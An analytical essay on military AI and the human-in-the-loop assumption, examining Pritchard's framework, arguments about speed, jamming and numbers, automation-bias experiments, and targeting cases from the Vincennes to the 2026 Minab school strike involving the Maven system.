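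Pritchard judged the United States mostly by what its officials promised, and China mostly by what outside analysts inferred from its writings. If he had judged China by its promises and the United States by its weapons, his conclusions about the two countries might have been reversed. The Phalanx gun, for example, had been on American ships for nearly forty years by 2019, and in automatic mode it is a clear case of semi-open grip.

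### Where the directive allowed more

The 2012 directive did not prohibit any category of autonomous weapon outright. Pritchard read it as permitting autonomous weapons "only against material targets within specific conditions", such as an attack that leaves little time to respond, but those are the conditions for skipping the senior review. Senior officials could still approve a weapon that didn't meet them, including one that selected people as targets.

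This undermines his placement of the United States, if the placement is meant to describe policy. The directive already had a procedure for semi-open weapons. It barely addressed role-exchange, because it regulates weapons and not planning software. Commanders were therefore free to let an AI design a campaign and then sign the orders themselves, which is semi-closed grip. The directive did not forbid even a fully open arrangement, although any autonomous weapons in it might have needed approval.

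A defender of Pritchard could fairly reply that he was describing how the Army intended to fight, and that permission to build a weapon doesn't explain how to use it. The Army's concept for multidomain operations did picture AI mainly as an aid to human staffs, and the directive gave officers no advice on when to let machines choose which radars to attack. His map is more persuasive as a criticism of American operational thinking than as a summary of American rules.

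But Pritchard isn't consistent about the map. In one chapter he says the American theory assumes that human-in-the-loop models alone will be enough, and in another he says it includes human-on-the-loop models too. He places human-on-the-loop models in the semi-open and fully open quarters, so the second version would extend the United States well beyond the fully closed quarter. His text also describes a Chinese tendency towards high autonomy and high role-exchange, which is the definition of fully open grip, yet his diagram puts China's settled position in two other quarters. He writes that the Americans lack the tools to operate in 75 per cent of the theoretical space, but that figure comes from counting three of the four quarters and doesn't measure anything about either army.

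### What later evidence adds

American policy since 2019 has moved towards the semi-open quarter. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. Hegseth's memo, the plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command and the Senate committee's wish to "maximize uses" of autonomy are further signs of this shift. They don't establish how commanders will use the machines, since a cheap drone may still need approval before it attacks, and "speed wins" in a memo about adopting AI refers to procurement more than to battle. Still, it is now hard to argue that the United States plans only for AI that gives advice.

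The best support for Pritchard's view of China comes from the Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power. It described a new core concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", in which Chinese forces would use big data and AI to find key vulnerabilities in the American operational system and then strike them. That fits his claim that AI would serve systems destruction warfare. China's category of acceptable weapons, which are highly autonomous but under human control, also fits the semi-open quarter.

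Other findings give less reason to think that China is ahead in handing decisions to machines. For a 2024 report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by Chinese defence experts, who saw serious technical obstacles to using AI in war. Many of their worries resembled American ones, and any army that distrusts its data and networks has reason to keep people involved.

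Pritchard left open whether China would centralise authority or pass it down, and the answer is still unclear. In 2024 China broke up its Strategic Support Force and put the new forces for information, cyberspace and space directly under the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body. This may indicate a preference for central control of the networks that military AI needs. But how far to centralise human command and how much autonomy to give machines are separate choices, so the Commission could control the networks tightly and still let a drone at the front choose its own target. Pritchard expected China's lack of a mission-command tradition to force a decision between the two kinds of command. A government that distrusts its junior officers might instead prefer to give authority to machines whose limits it has set.

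## What is the case for dropping the human-in-the-loop assumption?

An army can drop the assumption by letting its planners study operations in which no one approves each action, or by letting machines fight that way. Pritchard mostly wants the study, because he thinks officers who take a human in the loop for granted never ask what the other arrangements would require. The more familiar arguments, about speed, jamming, numbers and rivals, go beyond study and imply that an army that insists on approving each action will lose.

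### Speed

If one side needs two seconds to respond and the other needs two minutes, the slower side keeps making decisions about a situation that no longer exists. In 2017, retired US Marine general John Allen and AI company founder Amir Husain called where this might lead "hyperwar". The think tank American Security Project quotes their definition, "a type of conflict where human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. Husain and Allen expect what is, in Pritchard's terms, a fully open grip, in which people give broad instructions and machines plan, act and adapt, making thousands of decisions without further input and taking many actions at once.

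Husain's position is less absolute than the word "hyperwar" suggests. In Fifth Domain's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017), he speaks of shrinking the OODA cycle "to nothingness", but he leaves the decision to start a war with people. He also thinks people may have to keep approving shots for some time, especially in limited conflicts. In his view, too much human control would leave an army vulnerable to a faster enemy, but giving up too much of it too soon would put safety and transparency at risk.

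The argument is strongest for missile defence. The historian Lawrence Freedman, in a foreword to Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie's *Human, Machine, War* (2025), accepts that only a machine can work out quickly enough where a missile is going, what it might hit and which interceptors are available. But he points out that this problem is narrow and comes with plenty of information. Many other military problems, such as allocating scarce resources, are broader and less well documented.

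Removing human approval also gains little unless approval is a large part of the delay. Suppose a drone takes five minutes to find a lorry, an officer takes 30 seconds to approve the attack, and a second drone takes 20 minutes to arrive. Removing the officer would shorten the process by about 2 per cent. But if a missile will land in 15 seconds, waiting 30 seconds for approval makes defence impossible.

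Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that a faster loop is not necessarily better. Boyd's fuller version of the loop gives most weight to "orient", the step where people interpret what they observe using their experience, their culture and new information. Orientation affects both what they decide and what they notice next. Johnson accepts that AI can help with observing, but thinks that commanders who automate the whole loop remove the judgement that makes it useful. An automated gun could complete its loop perfectly thousands of times a day and still be watching only for rockets after the enemy had started mining the harbour.

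Boyd also believed the fast rhythm of small units has to fit within the slower rhythm of higher headquarters, or the force loses coherence. Pritchard expects faster tactical decisions to speed up the operational level in proportion. Software could probably speed up much of the staff work, but it can't make an ally agree to a landing sooner or a tanker sail faster.

Johnson doubts that armies can contain the effects of AI by restricting it to small tactical decisions. A drone might hit a neutral country's border post in a fraction of a second, and diplomats might then need weeks to settle the crisis. He also recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved an automated warning of a missile attack. Light reflecting off clouds had triggered the false warning, and a faster response would have been much worse.

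Some of Johnson's technical objections are out of date, because he was writing about narrow systems tied to fixed training data, and current models handle unfamiliar problems far better. His points about politics and the rhythm of command don't depend on how capable the machine is. But he grants that automation is generally an asset where information is good and judgements are fairly predictable, which is true of much of missile defence.

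Human slowness can equally be a reason to slow the machines down. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An army that chooses when to attack can often wait for the check, but a crew under missile attack can't.

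### Jamming

An operator can't approve an attack when jamming blocks communication with the drone. Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish a mission after Russian jamming has cut them off from their operators, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). Autonomy also helps Russian drones get through Ukrainian jamming. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that two zones of jamming over Kyiv block Shahed attack drones that depend on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still strike the city.

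This is good evidence that drones need some autonomy, but a drone can steer itself without choosing its target. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that operators in Ukraine still fly their drones by hand until the last stretch, when a neural network recognises the object and guides the drone into it. If the operator picked out the object before the link failed, a human was in the loop for the attack, and the drone behaved like a fire-and-forget missile. According to the article, full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

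Armies can also protect the link by controlling drones through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which gives off no radio signal for an enemy to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 per cent. The cable limits how far a drone can fly, so it does not work for a weapon that has to cross a country.

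Another option is to put the person who approves attacks closer to the fighting. If a lieutenant near the front has that authority, jamming the link to headquarters matters less. Johnson fears that AI will make this harder, because senior officers with live pictures of the battle will be tempted to make tactical decisions themselves. When the link failed, their juniors would have little practice in making those decisions.

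The difficult case is a long-range drone that loses contact before anyone has chosen a target. If a person must approve the attack, the drone has to turn back or wait, and the mission may fail. If the drone can attack without approval, no one can correct it if it mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Maksym Savanevskyi explains why AI guidance may make jamming less effective and discusses using decoys to counter AI guidance.

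### Numbers

Even with a perfect link and plenty of warning, there may be too many decisions for the people available. Suppose *N* decisions are waiting, each takes *t* seconds to review, and *m* reviewers have *T* seconds to finish. They can review everything only if

*N* × *t* ≤ *m* × *T*

The left side is the work to be done and the right side is the attention available for it. If 40 objects are flying towards a base and each review takes 15 seconds, reviewing them all takes 600 seconds of attention. Three reviewers with 120 seconds each have 360 seconds in total, so they can review 24 objects and must leave 16. To look at all 40, they could spend an average of only 9 seconds on each.

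With a human in the loop, no one shoots at the other 16 objects and some may hit the base, while with a human on the loop, the gun fires at them without anyone having looked. If software also orders the queue, it largely determines which objects no one reviews.

The enemy can increase the number of reviewers needed by adding cheap decoys, which increases *N*, or by firing from closer in, which reduces *T*. Five reviewers would be just enough for 40 objects, but 400 objects would take 50. The inequality is also optimistic, because it assumes reviewers can pool their attention freely. An object that appears 10 seconds before impact can't have a 15-second review, however many reviewers are idle.

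The defenders can also reduce the time needed for review. If software predicts that 25 of the 40 objects will land in empty fields, the crew has 15 left to review, which takes 225 of its 360 seconds. Or an officer could approve a response to the whole salvo in a single decision. Both methods keep a person involved, but the first relies on the software's predictions and the second relies on the software grouping the objects correctly.

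A staff planning air strikes, by contrast, sets most of the numbers itself. If one officer needs half an hour to check each building, 40 buildings take 20 hours of work, and three officers on an eight-hour shift have 24. If software then proposes 80 buildings, the officers no longer have enough time, but usually nothing forces the army to bomb all 80 that day. The number of targets is therefore a much better argument for automatic defence than for automatic attack.

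### How many vehicles can one person run?

Roboticists use a related formula for the number of vehicles one operator can manage, which they call fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, start with two quantities. Neglect time is how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator then has to spend on the robot to bring it back to its best. Roughly,

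fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it, one operator can handle four drones, attending to the other three while the first flies by itself. More autonomy usually means a longer neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time as their measure of a robot's autonomy.

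The result is an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. Neglect time gets shorter in cluttered surroundings and when the operator demands better performance. In a mixed team, each robot must be able to wait while the operator deals with the rest. Suppose one of the four drones is over a village and can go only 30 seconds without attention. The other three need 60 seconds of attention in total, so the operator can't manage all four. A team that includes the village drone can have at most two drones.

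People also misjudge how long they can leave a robot alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguished the time a robot can manage by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots the people in their study could handle. For example, if each check takes 20 seconds, an operator who leaves each drone alone for 40 seconds can manage at most three, but could manage four by leaving each alone for the 60 seconds it can handle.

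Fan-out is a stronger argument for autonomous flying than for autonomous attack. Drones that cruise for an hour without help have a very long neglect time, so one person could supervise dozens of them. But if they all reach the enemy together and each strike needs the operator's permission, decisions will queue up as they did with the forty objects. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, expect AI to ease the limits on how many forces one headquarters can control, much as automation does in missile defence. However, they distinguish teams of people and machines from full autonomy, in which people only design and start the system.

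### A rival that delegates more

An army persuaded by all these replies might keep human approval while its enemy does not. Pritchard expects commanders who face an enemy with comparable AI to move towards a semi-open or fully open grip for this reason. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, wrote that Replicator, the drone programme meant to counter China, could lead to earlier decisions on lethal autonomy. Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, want the United States to keep its competitive edge, but with safer, explainable AI.

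If delegating decisions to machines wins battles, each country has a reason to delegate whatever the other does. Both may end up with fast weapons that neither can reliably stop, even though both might have preferred to keep human approval. Each country also treats the other's precautions as evidence of a threat. Pritchard notes that the United States has hesitated to set policies that might encourage its rivals to field autonomous systems openly, so the American position may be partly an attempt to influence other countries.

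This argument depends on whether delegating decisions to machines wins battles. If it mainly produces faster mistakes, it puts the army that tries it at a disadvantage. The answer probably varies by task. A country whose rival automates missile defence may have to do the same, because a slower defence fails. But it doesn't follow that the country should stop having people review lists of buildings to strike because its rival has.

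A country can also compete without copying its enemy. Kaushal and colleagues warn that Britain and the United States won't have a lasting technological lead in AI, and that China could match them. The researchers suggest seeking an advantage in how well people and machines work together. Britain and the United States trust their forces to adapt at the lowest level, which authoritarian rivals may find hard to imitate even with the same technology. This is a forecast, and it may be biased because it favours the side making it.

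### Active Defense and AirLand Battle

Pritchard's main argument for dropping the assumption is historical. In October 1973, Egyptian forces with Soviet anti-tank missiles and air defences drove back Israeli tanks and aircraft near the Suez Canal. Pritchard follows the Army historian John Romjue, who estimates that each side in the war lost about half its combat power in two weeks. The United States had traditionally relied on its industry and on mobilising large forces, but a war in Europe this destructive could be decided before those forces arrived.

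General William DePuy, the first head of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, concluded that the Army had to win the first battle. The Army's 1976 doctrine, Active Defense, put as much firepower as possible near the front. Units would move sideways to reinforce one another while already under attack, with no tactical reserve behind them.

The Soviet army planned to attack in successive waves, or echelons. The Active Defense doctrine concentrated on destroying the first. Nuclear weapons or a political settlement were supposed to deal with the rest, so officers had little reason to include the second wave in their picture of the battle. Critics also complained that the doctrine gave up the initiative, suited only Europe and reduced fighting to calculations of weapon ranges and numbers.

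Over the next few years, Army planners abandoned the idea of a single decisive battle. They used 150 simulations of a corps fighting in Europe to examine where and how its forces should act together. They also focused more on disrupting the second echelon. Another concept, the Integrated Battlefield, extended the "first battle" to at least 72 hours and 150 kilometres. General Donn Starry combined this work in 1980, and the Army published the result as AirLand Battle in its 1982 field manual.

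Under AirLand Battle, the Army and Air Force would attack the enemy's rear forces while the fight at the front continued. A commander could try to delay a Soviet division two days' march away so that the troops at the front would meet it later or in pieces. Someone had to coordinate these actions over a much larger area and longer period, so the manual formally introduced the operational level of war, on which Pritchard's subject, operational art, depends.

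Active Defense and AirLand Battle responded to the same weapons and the same enemy, but their writers pictured the battlefield very differently because they started from different assumptions. Pritchard believes the assumption of a human in the loop has a similar effect on planners today, so that they see AI as something that advises a staff and don't ask when a machine should carry out a plan by itself or design one.

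The history does show that an assumption can keep planners from seeing their options. The second echelon existed whether or not American doctrine accounted for it, and officers needed new concepts before they could plan against it properly. Similarly, a staff that expects to approve every strike may never decide what its drones should do when they lose contact.

Giving up the assumption of a single battle revealed a dangerous option as well as a useful one, so this example doesn't show that the options an assumption hides are better. Planners explored using nuclear and chemical weapons against the second echelon, and the Army later chose the name "AirLand Battle" partly to distance its doctrine from that concept.

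The case also doesn't establish that AirLand Battle would have worked against the Soviet army, which the United States never fought. Pritchard says he examines how the theory developed, not how armies applied it. He also notes that AirLand Battle itself assumed the enemy wouldn't deny American forces the use of the air. The four forms of grip have had less testing than AirLand Battle had before 1982, since Pritchard reports nothing comparable to the 150 simulations.

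The assumption that the first battle will decide the war is only a forecast, and evidence about Soviet forces could prove it wrong. The assumption that a human will be in the loop can be a forecast that human approval will be quick enough, but it can also express a decision that people should control each use of force. Evidence about missile speeds could refute that forecast, but couldn't by itself settle whether an army should accept slower attacks in return for human control.

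### Studying an option without adopting it

The staff planning the airfield operation could war-game it under all four forms of grip. They might find that requiring approval for each strike leaves four enemy radars working, and still decide to keep the requirement because the area is full of civilian transmitters. They would then have dropped the human-in-the-loop assumption while still requiring approval. Knowing the requirement's effect, they could also look for other ways to deal with the four radars.

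An army can also do the opposite, in that its officers may still assume a human is in the loop when their reviewers have nine seconds for each object and a hundred more are on the way. No one has decided to drop the requirement, but little of it is left in practice. Pritchard's case for studying the alternatives is strongest here, because planners who never question the assumption are unlikely to notice when it stops being true.

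Practising with machines that act without human approval can make an army more inclined to adopt them, though, because it will buy the equipment, train people to use it and perhaps come to see this way of operating as normal. Kaushal and colleagues expect human-machine teams to serve as stepping stones towards greater autonomy, partly because they let armed forces develop and test it. Military staff can guard against this by writing down, before an exercise, what evidence would justify removing human approval for a particular task. For missile defence, they might compare the number of missiles that get through while the crew is deciding with the number of friendly aircraft the crew saves by refusing to fire. That comparison depends on how often people catch the machine's mistakes.

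## How good a safeguard is human approval?

A person who approves attacks can prevent a mistake only by noticing it and refusing. Two opposite tendencies make this less likely. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is right.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, an officer attacks something the machine has wrongly marked as a target. In an error of omission, the officer misses a real threat because the machine raised no alarm. Approval is a check only on errors of commission, because the officer has nothing to approve or refuse when there is no alarm.

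### The Vincennes and the Patriots

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and helps the crew identify them. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner. Under extreme stress and with only minutes to decide, the crew rejected this identification, judged the plane hostile and fired. According to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel on a ship within range of enemy aircraft. On this account, the process failed at the step that relied on human judgment.

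The opposite happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. A Patriot has to distinguish friendly aircraft from ballistic missiles and from missiles that home in on radars. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the losses partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe. An automated aid made the first error. The established practice was to default to the automated settings, and a series of human and machine failures followed.

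The Patriot losses are weaker evidence about approval, because a crew that leaves a weapon on its automated settings is closer to supervising it than to approving each shot. Still, the two cases show why it is hard to write a simple rule for crews. Trusting the machine would have saved the airliner, but distrusting it might have saved the two jets. A crew needs some way to tell which situation it is in, which is difficult when it has only a few minutes and the information on a screen.

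### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military setting. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They showed automation bias if they switched from a correct answer to the algorithm's wrong one, and algorithm aversion if they kept a wrong answer despite the algorithm's correct advice.

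People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence also made a difference. A short introductory course on a new targeting program might therefore leave officers too trusting. The experiment can't establish this, though, because it compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

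Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect soldiers to identify aircraft differently from the public. Kahn and colleagues later tested this at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers had reasoned that cadets might rely on the machine because they expect to fight at high speed without much technical knowledge of AI, or might be more careful because they study AI and expect to use it when lives depend on it. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public.

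This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that the training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small amount of course credit for a survey that typically took twelve minutes, and they were not under fire. Bode (2025) notes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that people defer to machines more under the kind of pressure and stress normal in war. The experiment is better evidence of how future officers reason about AI in a classroom than of how they would treat a target on a night shift after reviewing dozens of others.

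Better software may not solve the problem, because people apparently stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. In a 2016 review of earlier experiments, which Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An army that adopts a more accurate program may therefore lose some of the benefit because its people review the output less carefully.

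### What a weak check lets through

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers reject 5 per cent of the 900 correct targets and approve the other 855. The share of approved targets that are wrong then depends on how many of the 100 wrong ones the reviewers catch.

| | No review | Reviewers catch 80% of errors | Reviewers catch 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct targets approved | 900 | 855 | 855 |
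| Wrong targets approved | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total approved | 1,000 | 875 | 935 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 10% | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In general, if *e* is the share of proposed targets that are wrong, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *r* the share of correct targets they reject, then

share of approved targets that are wrong = *e*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

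With careful reviewers, this is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.855), or 2.3 per cent. If *c* equals *r*, the review does not lower the share of approved targets that are wrong. Reviewers who reject 5 per cent of 1,000 targets at random approve 855 correct ones and 95 wrong ones, so a tenth of the approved list is still wrong. Occasional refusals therefore do not prove that reviewers are catching errors.

All the invented reviewers are humans in the loop. A headquarters that counted approvals would see 875 in one case and 935 in the other, and might well take the higher number as a sign that the software was good.

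In the same illustration, suppose engineers halve the number of wrong targets from 100 to 50, but the reviewers relax, as Lyell and Coiera described, and catch 20 per cent of the errors instead of 80. Forty wrong targets now get through, twice as many as before the improvement. Forty also get through if the software proposes 2,000 targets at the original error rate and the reviewers still catch 80 per cent of the errors. Those reviewers would have half as much time for each target unless the army added more reviewers.

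These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for any recent war. Every error also counts equally in them, although one wrong target may be an empty shed and another a school.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Israel has used two programs, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports alleged that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted under its rules of engagement. They mention the dispute only in a footnote and don't try to resolve it.

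If they are right, operators may have had more time than the early reports claimed, but much of the risk depended on a threshold that commanders chose before any operator saw a name. Suppose a program's confidence scores are accurate and a commander accepts everyone with a score of 80 per cent. About one in five of them will be the wrong person. An operator who rereads the program's evidence can't reduce that error rate much without finding something the program missed.

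### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States relied heavily on AI when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons to attack them. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Built by the data company Palantir, it combines intelligence from many sources in one program where staff can plan strikes.

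Before the war with Iran, an Army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than two thousand. In the first 24 hours of the war, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets, and after a month the total was 13,000. These figures, reported by Kahn and colleagues and by O'Connor, show that targeting became much faster, but they don't measure how many of the targets were wrong or how long anyone spent on each.

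One target on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit it and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation.

The error was years old. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall was built between them between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite pictures, reported by Air Force Times. By the time of the strike, the school had its own website. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's summary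 of American press reports. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026).

### AI's part in the Minab strike

The best-supported explanation begins with a human error that staff could also have made with paper maps. People briefed on the preliminary military investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, created the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

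*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), from EconoTimes, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied on anonymous sources for its account of Maven's role. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

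Officials also said, according to CCTV, that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, some staff relied on the software for a check that its maker had never promised. This would be automation bias, specifically an error of omission, because they would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

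Other sources reject the emphasis on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that people checking the target against old information would probably not have suspected a mistake unless they compared new satellite pictures with earlier ones. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since people could have supplied the wrong record, the software could have passed it on, and other people could have approved it because it came from the software.

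The role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is less clear. The Decoder relays reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Semafor says only that Maven draws some of its data from such models. Neither account establishes that Claude played any part in choosing the school.

The public also doesn't know who approved the strike, what that person saw, or how long they looked at it. Forty-six Democratic senators and more than 120 Democratic representatives wrote to the Pentagon in March to ask for an explanation, and the representatives asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the Minab strike.

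In September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. Oliverio reported that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. One of them, the former State Department official Steven Feldstein, later told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. He gave no figure, so this is an informed judgement.

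### Choices made before the person looks

Suppose a program examines 3,000 vehicles and shows an officer the 40 it classifies as missile launchers, ranked by score, each with the two pictures that best support the classification. The officer may reject any of the 40, but won't see a launcher that the program missed among the other 2,960. The officer also can't consider a picture that the program left out, such as one of a supposed launcher at a petrol station, which might suggest that it is an ordinary lorry. The program has already made most of the choices, even though the officer has full authority to approve or reject what it shows.

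Annett and Giordano argue in *Losing the Loop* that this kind of ranking, framing and filtering partly determines the decision. They expect the person's role to shrink in stages. At first the machine analyses data and the person decides. As the machine takes over more of the sorting, and the pace of operations leaves less time to think, the person becomes a supervisor. Real influence then moves to the people who designed the system and authorised its use. Meanwhile, the machine's good record makes everyone less inclined to question it.

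They add that commanders may judge the results of an attack using the same data that led to it. At Minab, a damage assessment based on the old record would have listed the strike as the successful destruction of a military building, which would have made the next recommendation look more trustworthy.

Annett and Giordano call the effects on people's thinking "measurable" but offer no measurements. The cadets at West Point are some evidence against the idea that officers will inevitably stop questioning the machine. Commanders have always depended on people who filter information for them. A general choosing between three staff plans doesn't see the ten the staff discarded. Kahn and colleagues think critics often blame the software for human error, except where an army's procedures tell operators to follow the software's recommendations without thinking.

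Software does differ from a staff in some important ways. When a colonel leaves out a plan, the general can ask why, and another colonel might have kept it. A flaw in a program affects every list in every headquarters that uses it. Feldstein similarly warns that design flaws can cause outsized problems because the machine does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

DiNapoli objects that the term "human in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of human involvement, so it covers both an hour's study and a reflexive click. Bode warns that a person at the very end of the process may be "ornamental", and that attention to the final decision distracts people from earlier steps such as preparing the data. Data preparation seems to have mattered most at Minab, which is one reason some proposals would place human choices earlier in the process.

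### When people know better than the machine

Stanislav Petrov's refusal to believe the 1983 missile warning is the best-known example of a soldier using context to hold back. He reportedly reasoned that a real American attack would not begin with only a handful of missiles, drawing on general knowledge about war that was not built into the warning system.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends human judgement using a case in which his own failed. In 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that an AI system that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome, but he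 would not let one make the decision.

Ramos argues for keeping people in the decision because close combat depends on reading intentions. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier works out which from the child's behaviour and the surroundings. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude, where there is less to confuse them. He also believes that AI will never be able to make the soldier's judgment on the street, which is harder to defend because current models interpret unfamiliar scenes much better than those of a few years ago. His case for keeping people in the decision today doesn't depend on that prediction.

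Comparing the error rates of people and machines can be misleading, because people may be given the harder cases. Suppose a machine handles 900 clear cases and gets 9 wrong, while officers handle 100 confusing ones and get 5 wrong. The machine's error rate is 1 per cent and the officers' is 5 per cent, but the machine might have got 30 of the confusing cases wrong. Armies also tend to record the shots they fire but not the ones somebody decided against, so correct refusals rarely appear in the figures. Mistaken refusals can be just as hard to find, unless the spared target later attacks someone.

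An average also gives little information about which errors the person and the machine share. A reviewer who is wrong more often than the machine can still be valuable if the two make different mistakes, but even a more accurate reviewer adds almost nothing if both read the same faulty record.

### What makes approval effective

Reviewers need enough time to form their own view, but time alone would probably not have saved the school at Minab. An officer could have studied the outdated record for an hour and found no inconsistencies. The officer needed information from other sources, such as recent satellite pictures to compare with older ones, the school's website or the analyst's note from 2019.

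The House bill is meant to address this problem by requiring commanders to check every AI-generated target against a source that isn't AI, but as worded it may not. The Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated data was presumably such a source, and it would have confirmed the target, because the error was in the data before Maven used it. A second source is a useful check only if it could have disagreed with the first. The same is true of the reports Ramos received. If his snipers and machine-gunners had already heard that the enemy was close, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

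Reviewers also have to be free to reject targets. Feldstein complains that leaders have paid too much attention to how many targets they strike, and an officer who rejects a target lowers that number. One remedy is to involve people whose job is to look for reasons not to attack. Bloomberg's sources say that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school before the strike. The Associated Press reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon office responsible for such work, which stopped it from updating lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A former official there said the lists were already well known to be out of date. An article in Lawfare argues that the US military has the tools to reduce civilian harm but lacks the institutional commitment to use them.

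Training probably helps if it covers how a particular program fails as well as how to use it. Maven's users would have benefited from knowing that it might not flag old data. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them. One simple feature to request would be a warning that no one has checked a building's use for seven years.

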